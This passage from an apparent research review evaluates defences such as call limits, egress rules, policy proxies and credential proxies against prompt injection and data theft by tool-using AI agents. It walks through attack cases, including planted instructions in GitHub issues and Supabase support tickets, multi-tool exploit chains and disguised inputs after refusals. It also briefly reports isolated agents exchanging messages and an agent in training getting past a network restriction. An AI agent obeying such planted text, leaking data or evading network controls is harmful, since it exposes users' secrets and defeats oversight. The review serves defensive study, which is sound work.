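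These percentages come from very few cases. Wang and colleagues had 247 attacks and 88 legitimate tasks. They used 206 of the attacks and 70 of the tasks for training, which left 41 attacks and 18 tasks. All the attack success rates are multiples of 1/24, so the test probably used only 24 attacks, of which the full defence missed two.

They also report success rates of 4.6% to 10.0% for attacks of every length, including some with 24 turns. A rate of 4.6% requires a group of at least 65 attacks, but they held back only 41 from training. The breakdown by length therefore probably includes repeated runs or attacks from the training set, so it is weak evidence that the defence handles unfamiliar long attacks.

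Wang and colleagues tested prompt injection separately, using three agents in simulated banking and messaging environments. An attack that planted instructions over several turns succeeded 92.9% to 98.2% of the time without a defence and never with the trained memory. The memory performed only slightly better than the strongest existing defence, IPIGuard, which filters tool results through another model. With IPIGuard, the same attack succeeded 0.0% to 3.6% of the time, and the agents completed somewhat fewer legitimate tasks in two cases and the same number in the third.

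The training and test cases were different pairings of a legitimate task with an injected one. Wang and colleagues split the pairings at random, so many of the individual tasks in the test cases had probably also appeared in training.

### Denying network access after a sensitive read

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, July 2026) reports the closest test of the egress rule. It tests one security policy written in three forms: logic rules, Python code and instructions to a language model, gpt-oss-120b. Each form received the same structured facts about what the tools do and what the task permits, and then had to allow or block 12 single calls and eight multi-step workflows.

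In some of the workflows, an agent retrieves sensitive data and then makes an external request, or handles local files that contain credentials and then uses the network. In a worked example, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool passes review on its own, and the task permits each call. The policy blocks the update because it would send the database records to an outside service.

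All three forms decided all 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake then removed parts of the Python version. The first reduced version had no rules connecting a source of sensitive data with a way to send it out, and no exceptions for permitted combinations. The second also lacked some exceptions for single commands and the code that carried a block forward to later steps.

| Python version | Single calls decided correctly | Workflows decided correctly |
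|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Without rules on combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Simplified further | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

Without the rules on combinations, the software wrongly allowed four workflows but still classified every individual call correctly. This supports the argument that checks on individual calls miss harmful combinations, and shows that a fixed rule can catch them when the facts are correct. The language model also needed explicit rules. Given the same facts but no guidance on combinations, it wrongly blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one.

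The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software does what Ravindran and Deochake intended, since they acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules. The scenarios also gave the software facts about each tool, including facts from its source code, whereas an operator may have to infer them from a misleading description. No attacker tried to find a sink that the policy had missed.

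The policy also differs from the plain egress rule because it depends on whether the task authorises a transmission. A deployment task could authorise the package download but not other requests. The first reduced version lost its exceptions as well as its rules, so the four errors don't measure the effect of a single rule.

The eight workflows provide almost no evidence about false positives, because at most two of them were legitimate. The most simplified version wrongly allowed six, so the policy should block at least those six.

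### The missing comparison

None of these four studies tests the same agent on the same attacks with and without a call limit, or with and without the egress rule, so the evidence on both rules is indirect. It is stronger on what call limits can't do. A limit of three calls can't block a two-call chain, whichever model runs the agent, and this holds regardless of the success rates or who judged them. The success rates come from agents without either rule, so they can't be used to predict how many attacks would still succeed if the attacker had to work around one.

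ToolGuardian tests the egress rule's decisions, which depend on correct file labels and a complete list of ways to send data out. It doesn't measure how often real files are labeled correctly, or how often an agent finds an unlisted way out. The STAC attacks could help measure the latter, because their planner keeps trying after a refusal.

A direct test could run the public STAC chains under four conditions: no rule, a session-wide call limit, the egress rule, and both together. The agent would have to make every call itself, because a prefilled history would not increase the call counter or change the session label. The attacker would need to know the rules and be able to rebuild the chain after a block. The test would also have to give the same agent ordinary tasks, including some that require both a credential and network access in the same session.

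## Evidence from real applications and incidents

The planted-instruction attack in the deployment example needs a tool that brings in an outsider's text, a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) counts the publicly available MCP tools that can do each of these jobs. The study first appeared in September 2025, and the figures below come from a 2026 revision.

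### How common the ingredients are

Zhao and colleagues collected servers from two public directories and a GitHub list, keeping only those that a single command can install and start. This gave them 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. A language model and three human reviewers read the tools' descriptions and flagged 5,666 tools that seemed able to do at least one of the jobs. The researchers then had an agent in the code editor Cursor run the flagged tools, with fake secrets where possible, and confirmed 1,062 of them.

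| Capability | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in outside text | 487 (4.0%) | 128 (9.4%) |
| Reading private data | 406 (3.3%) | 155 (11.4%) |
| Sending data out | 190 (1.6%) | 96 (7.1%) |
| At least one of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

The published overlaps between servers don't quite add up to these totals, but the differences are only one or two servers.

The percentages are probably too low, because a tool that didn't run couldn't pass the test even if it had the capability being tested. The researchers had trouble obtaining the access tokens that about 30% of the servers needed for outside services, and other servers needed a complicated setup or failed to run. The 5,666 flagged tools make up 46.3% of the total, so the true share probably lies between 8.7% and 46.3%.

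Only two servers had confirmed tools for all three jobs, so someone reviewing servers one at a time would find almost none that could carry out the whole theft alone. But users connect several servers to one host, and the agent can combine their tools.

Zhao and colleagues tested such combinations by building ten chains from popular tools, nine across different servers and one within a single server. They planted instructions in a web page or an email, asked the agent in Cursor to open it, and let the agent act without approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials leaked anything. The chain that never leaked data required the agent to copy work plans into the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is harder to lead through tools that have little to do with one another.

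The model also made a large difference. In a separate test, stealing the data required the agent to fetch a page, read a file and email the contents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 never completed the theft in 75 trials each, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash completed it in 53 of 75. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much worse against the malicious users in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues did not test any defences, but the tools in their ten chains give some idea of how the two rules would have performed. Each chain combines three tools without nesting, so a limit of three calls could permit it. Four read something that might well contain a credential: a file, the environment variables (settings a program receives at startup), a configuration, or a log of recent tool calls. The other six read a spreadsheet, chat messages, a database, emails and, in two cases, project boards. An egress rule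 triggered only by credentials would probably have missed most of the six.

Two of the ten chains sent data out by email and one by chat message. The other seven created or changed something in an online service, such as a document, an issue or a marketing campaign. A list of sinks that contained only email and web requests would have covered only the two chains that used email.

### Vulnerabilities that need several tools

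Schneider and colleagues argue against checking tools one at a time, citing a figure from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, and 302 of them (82.7%) required more than one tool. The applications had 998 tools in total, and each had at least 2,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

Wu and colleagues used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. Their software works in four steps:

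1. It searches the tools' source code for dangerous functions that a tool's input can reach, such as a function that runs a system command. It found 199 tools with such functions.
2. It works backward from each of these tools to others that could supply the input, either directly or through a file or database. This produced 2,388 possible chains.
3. It writes a prompt for each chain and revises the prompt until the agent follows the chain five times in a row, which it achieved for 2,213 chains.
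4. It inserts a harmful input, through either the user's message or outside content, and checks whether the input takes effect. If the model refuses, the software disguises the input and tries again.

Wu and colleagues also use the word "sink", but they mean a dangerous function, whether or not it can send data out. Their vulnerabilities are mostly ways of taking control of a system:

| What the attacker can do | Vulnerabilities |
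|---|---|
| Run a system command | 121 |
| Send a request to an internal address | 97 |
| Run program code | 79 |
| Alter a database query | 45 |
| Run an expression through a page template | 23 |

None of these requires a sensitive read first, so the egress rule would not prevent them. This includes the 97 network requests, which count as successful when they reach a machine inside the organisation. An attacker who can run commands may then look for credentials and try to send them out, and the rule could still limit that.

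A call limit doesn't look promising either. Wu and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which an agent searches for a software fix, downloads it, saves it and runs it. The attack takes four calls, the same number as a legitimate repair, so a limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop the repair. They don't report the lengths of the 302 multi-tool chains, so we can't calculate how many a given limit would cut off.

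The share of separate programming mistakes that involve several tools may differ from 82.7%. There are 365 vulnerabilities but only 199 dangerous tools, so some vulnerabilities must end in the same tool. Restricting what that tool accepts, as Wu and colleagues recommend, could fix several of them at once.

The tests also show what an attacker could achieve with effort, which is more than would happen in ordinary use. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the original prompt and 95% with the revised one. In another sample, plain harmful inputs worked in 18.2% of trials and disguised ones in 88.6%. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 225 were triggered by a malicious user and 140 by outside content.

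The study shows that testing each tool alone misses many vulnerabilities in popular software. This supports checking combinations of tools, but it is not evidence for the egress rule specifically.

### The GitHub case

Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the security company used an issue to take private data from a demonstration account. The user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent then took these steps:

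1. It read the issues, including one with planted instructions.
2. It read the user's private repositories.
3. It wrote what it had found into a pull request in the public repository.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. GitHub's MCP server worked as designed, and Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing only the server.

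A limit on call depth would not have been triggered, because none of these steps requires nested calls. A low limit on call count might have been, since the agent read several repositories. But that limit would also block an agent from fixing an issue for a developer, which requires reading the issue, reading some code and opening a pull request.

An egress rule triggered by credentials would not have blocked the theft either, because the stolen data contained no credential. A broader rule could have stopped it by treating private repositories as sensitive and writes to public repositories as egress. That rule would have had to cover commits (saved changes to the code) as well as pull requests, because the private information was in a commit. A network gateway that allows traffic to GitHub would have let all of this activity through.

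Invariant Labs proposes a different rule, which limits the agent to one repository per session. The rule blocks any call that names a different repository from the one used in earlier calls. In this case it would have stopped the agent at the second step, before any private data entered the conversation, and nobody would have had to label the data.

The rule would also block some legitimate work that involves two repositories, such as updating a shared library and a program that uses it. It applies only to repository tools, so an agent could still read one private repository and email the contents. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, and its account doesn't include a measurement of how much work this one would block.

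Asking the user to approve each call might also have prevented the theft. Claude Desktop does this by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent run without approvals.

### The Supabase case

In July 2025, a similar demonstration by the security company General Analysis drew attention to Supabase, a database service. In the scenario that Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, recounts, a developer asks an agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. An attacker, posing as a customer, has already filed one that contains instructions. The agent takes three steps:

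1. It reads the tickets.
2. It reads a table of integration tokens, which are access keys for other services.
3. It adds the tokens to the attacker's ticket as a new message.

The attacker can then read the tokens by opening the ticket. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that the agent could write private data to a field the attacker could see.

Unlike the GitHub case, this one involves credentials, so the narrower egress rule could have been triggered. It would have had to classify the token table as sensitive, either by name or by scanning the result, and treat a database write as a sink. The second condition is easy to overlook because the database belongs to the company. In the sample catalogue by Schneider and colleagues, for example, the database tool is internal-only, so their session guard would have allowed the third step even if the tokens had been labelled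 correctly.

The write is dangerous only because the support application shows the message to a customer. Writing the tokens to a table that customers can't read would have kept them inside the company. Whoever writes the rule must therefore either know who can read each table or block every database write after a sensitive read.

| Rule | GitHub case | Supabase case |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on call depth | Would not fire | Would not fire |
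| Limit on call count | Would fire only if set very low | Would fire only if set very low |
| Egress rule triggered by credentials | Would not fire | Would fire if it covers the token table and database writes |
| Egress rule triggered by any sensitive read | Would fire if it covers private repositories and public commits | Would fire on the same conditions |
| Network gateway that permits the service | Would not fire | Would not fire |

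These judgments come from the published accounts, since nobody reports having repeated either attack with the rules in place.

Supabase's server has a read-only mode. Willison points out that this removes the attacker's exfiltration route, because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. The mode works from the first call and doesn't require anyone to label the tokens. However, an agent that also has email or web access could still send the tokens out that way, and Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

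The database's permissions did not block the agent's access to the tokens. Supabase lets developers restrict which rows each user may read, but the agent was using a privileged role that General Analysis described as bypassing these restrictions. Supabase objects that MCP doesn't bypass them, but concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case.

Supabase had already tried defences that depend on a model's judgement. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. It also tried using language models to detect dangerous content. Supabase reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data.

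### Recurring weaknesses in NVIDIA's tests

NVIDIA employs a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of its work on agents, most of them connected to chat services. The agents that the team managed to exploit typically had the same weaknesses:

- People could use the agent without proper authorisation.
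- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted outbound network connections.
- The agent could read secrets in plaintext, meaning without encryption.

NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents the team tested or how often each weakness occurred. The post recommends NVIDIA's own sandbox, among other products, so the company has a commercial interest in the advice.

The tests offer some direct evidence that blocking egress helps. Where an agent had strict network controls, the team had to work entirely through the agent, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. NVIDIA gives no figures for this effect.

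However, network controls didn't stop every theft, because the team could often persuade an agent to reveal credentials in its chat replies. The egress rule would cover this only if it also treated replies as a sink.

Some of the agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. A colleague, or someone who had taken over a colleague's account, could therefore obtain credentials without sending anything outside the organisation. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person using it.

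The team found secrets in environment variables, code repositories, command histories and several kinds of configuration file. A rule that recognises sensitive reads by file path would need to cover all of these files, and it would still miss environment variables, which an agent can read with a command. Correct labelling, which the egress rule assumes, is therefore hard to achieve in practice.

Software developers routinely run tests and install packages, and either can execute code that an attacker has supplied. NVIDIA found that models assigned to review commands tend to approve these commands because they look normal. Even without a command tool, an agent that can write files may be able to change one that another program later executes. If that program sends data out, it does so without a tool call for the egress rule to check.

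For these reasons, NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections except to a short list of destinations, with controls that the agent can't change.

### State that crosses or disappears between sessions

IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* reports that an OpenClaw agent lost its memory of its earlier actions when testers reset it during a test by the security company Okta. A session label stored with the agent's history could be lost in the same way.

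In 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security test, and OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had got past a network restriction.

### Thefts that nobody counts

These cases can't establish how often agents leak data in this way. Security companies staged the GitHub and Supabase attacks to show that they were possible. Calculating a rate would require the number of agent sessions in which an attack could have happened and the number in which one did, and none of the accounts gives either figure. Zhao and colleagues measured how many servers have useful tools and how often a planted instruction works, but not how often anyone plants one.

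Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim might not notice such a leak. In both demonstrations, the service's records would show an authorised account reading data and then writing a pull request or a ticket message.

Prevented attacks are even harder to observe. If the egress rule stops a theft, the only trace may be a denied call in a log, and a harmless package download that was blocked would leave the same kind of entry. The company may never find out which it was, and has little reason to publish the incident if it does. Public cases therefore come mostly from agents whose defences were missing or failed, so they can't show how often either rule works.

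Operators could collect better evidence from their own logs. For each denied call, they could record the sensitive read that triggered the rule, the destination, and whether a person later judged the call legitimate. They could then count how many suspected thefts the rule blocked and how many ordinary tasks it interrupted.

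## False positives in legitimate work, and how to reduce them

A false positive is a legitimate call or workflow that a rule blocks. An operator could measure the false positive rate directly by running the rule on a sample of ordinary work and having someone judge whether each blocked call or workflow was legitimate. Most available figures measure related quantities instead, such as how long ordinary runs are or how many tool combinations a rule forbids.

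### Ordinary runs are longer than attacks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt set off around ten actions on average, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. If those actions correspond to tool calls, a typical session contains roughly 40 of them, compared with two to six in a STAC attack chain.

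A per-prompt limit has to allow at least ten tool calls for the average prompt to finish, and a limit of ten permits every STAC chain. Waxell's default allows 24 calls, so if it counted calls across a whole session, it would end the average session a little over halfway through.

A tight limit would also be most restrictive for the people who get the most from the agent. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices. The figure was about 16 when users left most of the planning to Claude.

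The longest runs have also been getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which gives durations rather than call counts, reports that the 99.9th percentile turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. An operator who sets a limit from last year's runs will probably have to revise it.

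A loose limit meant to stop runaway loops interrupts much less legitimate work. If ten is the arithmetic mean, at most 10% of prompts can set off 100 or more actions, because a larger share would push the mean above ten. Likewise, at most 1% can reach 1,000. Anthropic reports that some prompts exceed 100 actions, so a limit of 100 would still interrupt some real work. The software could ask the user whether to continue instead of ending the run.

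In interactive sessions, users already do part of the job of a tool-call counter. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of user interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. A counter is most useful in unattended runs, where nobody is watching. The session data exclude these runs, although they make up a substantial share of activity.

### The combinations that DSCC refuses

For the egress rule, the most complete count comes from Schneider and colleagues. They ran DSCC's initial check on every pair and triple of the 16 policies in their sample catalogue, and did the same for the 32 tools that share those policies. Clearance mode, unlike taint mode, requires all tools in a session to have the same classification.

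| Combinations | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs of policies are blocked because their classifications differ. The other four all involve the email policy, which has the same classification as four internal policies but sends data out and sets a boundary control to Deny. The email policy is therefore incompatible with every other policy, so an agent that can send email can't use any other tool, even to look up a wiki page to quote. The same follows from the counts for taint mode, where the 69 permitted pairs are the 66 pairs among the 12 internal-only policies and the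 three pairs among the Public ones, which leaves none for email.

These percentages are not false-positive rates. The enumeration counts each combination once, however often anyone uses it. An air-gapped laboratory paired with a chat notifier has the same weight as a file reader paired with a web client, which a coding agent might use every day. The enumeration also does not separate combinations an attacker would want from those an employee needs.

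The result also depends on what the catalogue contains, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. If the operator added four more internal-only policies, DSCC in taint mode would block 67 of 190 pairs (35.3%), although no existing task would be affected. The table shows a similar effect, with lower rates for tools than for policies, because several tools share a policy and DSCC always permits two tools with the same policy.

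The rate for a particular agent can be far from any of these. Of the 32 tools, 22 mirror those of a production coding agent. DSCC would refuse a session that requested all 22 in either mode, because they include both a confidential file reader and outbound web tools. Without the two web tools, there would be no such conflict among the other 20 in taint mode, but clearance mode would still refuse them because they have three different classifications.

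Usage data could in principle supply the missing weights, but the broad datasets don't include sequences of tool calls. On its public API, which other companies use to build agents, Anthropic analyses tool calls one at a time and can't reconstruct how they combine. Counting how often a sensitive read precedes a send requires records of whole sessions, with labels on the data.

### How far overblocking is recoverable

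Schneider and colleagues defend strict blocking and conclude that compositional checks should be on by default. They argue that blocking a legitimate chain annoys users, but the operator can see the error and correct the policy, whereas a leak can't be undone.

The comparison weighs one leak against one blocked task, but leaves out how often each occurs. Let *p* be the share of matches that are real thefts, *L* the harm from a leak and *B* the harm from blocking a legitimate task. Blocking every match is worthwhile if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*. If one match in 1,000 is a theft, a leak has to do more than 999 times as much harm as a blocked task. That seems plausible for a database of medical records. It is less clear for an access key that the company can revoke within minutes, though an attacker may have used the key by then. Nobody has published a value for *p*, so this calculation can't show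 whether blocking every match is worthwhile in a given deployment.

Recovering a blocked task also depends on somebody fixing the policy in time. DSCC helps by recording which tool's policy caused the refusal. But only that policy's owner can relax it, while the developer whose work has stopped is the one with a reason to ask. If the blocked deployment contains an urgent security fix, a day's delay may cause irreversible harm.

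Overblocking can also lead to leaks. Schneider and colleagues observe that tool developers usually prefer the most permissive policy that lets their tool run. Frequent refusals strengthen that preference, much as overclassified files under ADEPT-50 led people to downgrade documents routinely. A developer who relabels a confidential tool as Public to end the refusals opens the path that DSCC was blocking. Schneider and colleagues would limit such relabelling by having a central security team set minimum classifications. Their argument is persuasive for a single doubtful call, but over months of use, the number of false positives affects how accurate the labels remain.

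### Tasks completed under FIDES

In 2025, Costa and colleagues measured task completion with FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. The "basic" agent below has one label for the whole conversation, whereas FIDES can keep untrusted values in variables. All figures are averages over five runs with OpenAI's o1 model and no attack present.

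| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The checks cut the basic agent's average completion rate across the four environments from 84.0% to 44.4%. FIDES with checks reached 60.8%, so the finer labels recovered about 16 of the 40 points lost. With the weaker GPT-4o, the basic agent completed 41.9% of tasks with the checks, and FIDES completed 50.0%.

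These losses can't be divided among the policies, because Costa and colleagues assigned one of three policies to each tool and ran them together. Of the 27 tools, 21 had only the integrity check, which asks whether the decision to call the tool came from trusted data. Five tools, including the one for sending email, could run if they passed either the confidentiality or the integrity check. Only the tool for adding people to a calendar event had to pass both.

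The table therefore mostly shows how much the integrity policy hinders legitimate work. After a sensitive read, the egress rule would block every email, even one the user had explicitly requested, whereas FIDES would allow that email if only trusted data had influenced the decision to send it. The egress rule could do better or worse than FIDES on the same tasks, depending on how much of the data was marked as sensitive.

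Some of the failures in FIDES were by design. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. The software cannot distinguish this from obeying a planted instruction, so it blocks the payment. This is a false positive for the user who wrote the file, and improving the model would not remove it.

Other failures came from unnecessary tool calls. In one Slack task, GPT-4o listed all the channels although the user had named the right one. The untrusted channel names lowered the integrity of the conversation and interfered with the rest of the task. The egress rule has the same weakness, since an agent that opens a configuration file it doesn't need loses network access for the rest of the session. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer unnecessary calls.

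### Tasks completed behind an editing proxy

A more recent paper, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, August 2026), describes and tests Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a proxy between an agent and the services it uses. OBPE can deny a request, hold it for approval or narrow it. It can also edit the response, such as by removing a field or masking a password, before the agent receives it. The authors work at Redpanda, which runs a production version of the system.

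Four models attempted each of 71 tasks three times on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two services for tracking issues and support requests. One group of agents had six data-handling rules in their instructions, and another had the same rules plus OBPE.

| Outcome | Rules in the instructions | Same rules plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through | 57.6% | 0.2% |
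| Agent did the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did permitted work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Language models judged the last two rows. A second judge gave lower completion rates but showed the same pattern. Tasks completed fell from 72.5% to 56.1%, while tasks completed safely rose from 22.1% to 54.4%. When Millstone and colleagues compared matched tasks and weighted each family of similar scenarios equally, the gain in safe completion was 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

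Most of the 18.2-point fall in the second row may reflect intended blocking rather than overblocking. Ten of the 71 tasks called for something that the policy denies, and two called for something that it holds for approval. Agents behind OBPE completed none of these 12. If the other agents completed all of them, these tasks would account for 16.9 points of the fall.

The agents did the requested work 71.7% of the time on the 54 tasks where OBPE edited the exchange but let it proceed, and 90.0% of the time on the five tasks that needed no change. These rates include the agents' own mistakes, so the proxy did not cause all of the failures. As Millstone and colleagues point out, five tasks are too few to estimate how often OBPE would block harmless requests in ordinary use. They chose mostly test cases where the policy should act.

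The timing of a control affected how much useful work the agent completed. A separate comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested OBPE, in which a proxy edits the tool traffic, against a second model that reviewed the agent's replies. The agent completed 66.2% of the tasks with OBPE and 58.7% with the reviewer, which sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. Failures of the kind in the table's first row still occurred in 58.6% of trials with the reviewer, because the data had already reached the agent.

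### Splitting the deployment into sessions

The sample egress rule applied earlier would stop the legitimate deployment when the agent tries to download the missing package. It would also deny the pull request. DSCC would refuse the session before the agent read the log.

The splitting that Schneider and colleagues recommend could divide the deployment into three sessions:

1. Read the log and download the package.
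2. Read the configuration file and prepare the fix, with no network access.
3. Open the pull request.

Splitting the work into two sessions works well when the outbound step can come first. The first session works under the plain egress rule as long as the log contains nothing sensitive. The package then goes to the second session, and no secret has to go back to the first.

The third session is harder, because it needs a fix written by an agent that has read the key. The rule blocks the pull request as before if the fix keeps the second session's label, but without the label, a hijacked agent can hide the key in the fix. Somebody has to read the proposed change or scan it for secrets, and a scanner may miss a key that the agent has encoded or split.

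DSCC would also split the first session, because it classifies the file reader as confidential no matter which file the agent opens. One agent would read the log, and another would download the package. A fixed program could pass the package name between them after checking it against a list of approved packages, so that the name couldn't carry a secret.

Refusal rates are lower for pairs than for triples, which suggests that smaller sets of tools face fewer refusals. But 48 of the 51 pairs that DSCC blocks in taint mode combine an internal-only policy with an outbound one, and splitting a task across sessions can't help when a single step needs both. Each new session also starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent may have to repeat work. Schneider and colleagues argue that splitting eases the loss of functionality, but they enumerate policies and don't test whether agents can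 finish the divided tasks.

### Approval by a person

The software can ask a person to approve a matched call instead of denying it. In the deployment, the person would see a package download from a public registry, followed by a pull request. Approving both might take a minute. In the malicious run, the person would see an unfamiliar address and could refuse.

People may stop checking approval requests that come too often. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so a session of 40 actions could produce dozens of requests. In the usage figures mentioned earlier, Anthropic found full automatic approval about twice as common among users with 750 sessions as among those with fewer than 50.

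Anthropic interprets this as growing trust combined with active supervision, because experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The figures are also compatible with habituation, since someone tired of approving harmless actions might turn off the approval prompts and interrupt only after noticing a mistake. Interrupting can rescue a task that goes wrong over several minutes, but an agent can send out a key in a moment, and stopping it afterwards doesn't undo the leak.

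Human supervision is also less common in complex work. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones.

An egress rule triggers far fewer approval prompts than a check on every action, because it applies only to sends that follow a sensitive read. Prompting only for irreversible actions would be rarer still. Anthropic's classifier labeled 0.8% of tool calls on the API as irreversible, such as an email to a customer, which would mean about one prompt per 125 calls. But a web request with a key hidden in the address may look like an ordinary download, so a filter for irreversible actions could miss the call that leaks the key.

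Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers can start approving requests without checking them, and they suggest reviewing the policy when the number of requests rises. They don't measure the effect. To address the risk that an agent changes a request after somebody has approved it, their proxy stores a fixed copy of the call and applies the approval only to that copy. If nobody answers in time, the proxy denies the call. The released software doesn't include the later steps, so it shows only that nothing goes out while a call is waiting.

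Since a malicious user would approve their own theft, a shared agent also needs a second person to approve its sensitive sends.

### Lists of permitted destinations

An allowlist lets a restricted session contact named destinations without asking for approval. If the list includes the package registry, the deployment can complete its download, but it still stops at the pull request because the public code host can't safely go on the list.

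A narrower entry could permit pull requests to a private copy of the repository, where a person would review the change before publishing it. The registry entry should permit downloads but not uploads, or a hijacked agent could publish a package containing the key.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) measures how an allowlist affects legitimate tasks in a small test. The gateway it describes, also called aiAuthZ, runs on a separate machine from the agent and checks who is making each request, which tool they want and with what arguments. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala set the gateway to block transfers to anyone not on a list of known payees. With no attack, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash each completed 100% of the tasks without the gateway and 80% with it.

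The entire 20-point loss came from blocking one legitimate payment to a new payee. This implies that the test had only five such tasks, so 20% is a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere. The same error can occur in other settings, because a payee list can't distinguish a new payee chosen by the user from one chosen by an attacker.

The same test gives little evidence of a benefit. Kodathala attacked both agents in 20 combinations of a user task and a planted instruction, and no attack succeeded even without the gateway. The agents attempted seven calls the attacker wanted, including payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. Kodathala concludes that for the model whose attack success rate was already zero, the gateway on balance hindered useful work on these tasks.

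Asking for approval the first time an agent uses a new destination, then adding that destination to the allowlist, can reduce false positives. A legitimate payment to a new destination would then prompt an approval request instead of being blocked. But if someone approved an attacker's destination by mistake, agents could send data there in every later session, unless the allowlist entry expired or covered only one transaction.

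### Proxies that hold the credentials

The egress rule blocks the deployment because the agent has read a key it didn't need to see. A credential proxy avoids this by holding the key so that the agent doesn't read it. In aiAuthZ, the agent uses a named placeholder, and the gateway replaces it with the real secret only after authorising the call. OBPE also keeps its services' credentials on its own side of the boundary.

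In the deployment, the configuration file would contain a placeholder instead of the key. The agent could then read the file, download the package and open the pull request with no secret to leak. The operator would also have to stop treating every file under `config/` as sensitive, or the rule would keep blocking the work needlessly. None of Kodathala's experiments measures how many tasks this saves from being blocked.

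A hijacked agent can still misuse a credential it can't read. If it sends a request to delete a cloud server and the policy permits it, the gateway will insert the key and forward the request. The gateway must also replace a placeholder with the real key only in requests to that key's proper destination. Otherwise, the agent could address a request to an attacker's server, and the gateway would send the key there.

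The agent may also go around the proxy. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools still enabled, the model carried out the sensitive action through those tools and never contacted the gateway. When the credentials are stored elsewhere, an agent that bypasses the gateway finds no key, but it can still reach other private files. Kodathala's stricter setup gives the agent no access to the host's files and puts it on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway.

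Credentials can also reach the agent without going through the proxy. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access 12% of the time. If a user responds by pasting a key into the conversation, the key enters the agent's history, and an egress rule that checks only tool calls won't detect this. Users therefore need a convenient way to give the key to the proxy instead.

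Some secrets are part of the data the agent works on, like the table of integration tokens in the Supabase case. A proxy that only attaches credentials to requests would return those tokens to the agent, so it has to mask them in responses too. Millstone and colleagues tested this by adding protections to Claude Sonnet 4.6 one layer at a time. Before the last layer, 88.6% of trials had no failure and the agent completed 65.7% of the tasks. The last layer masked recognisable patterns in text, including credentials. With it, 100% of trials had no failure and the agent completed 66.2% of the tasks. Masking did not measurably reduce task completion here, but it can catch only secrets whose format someone has described.

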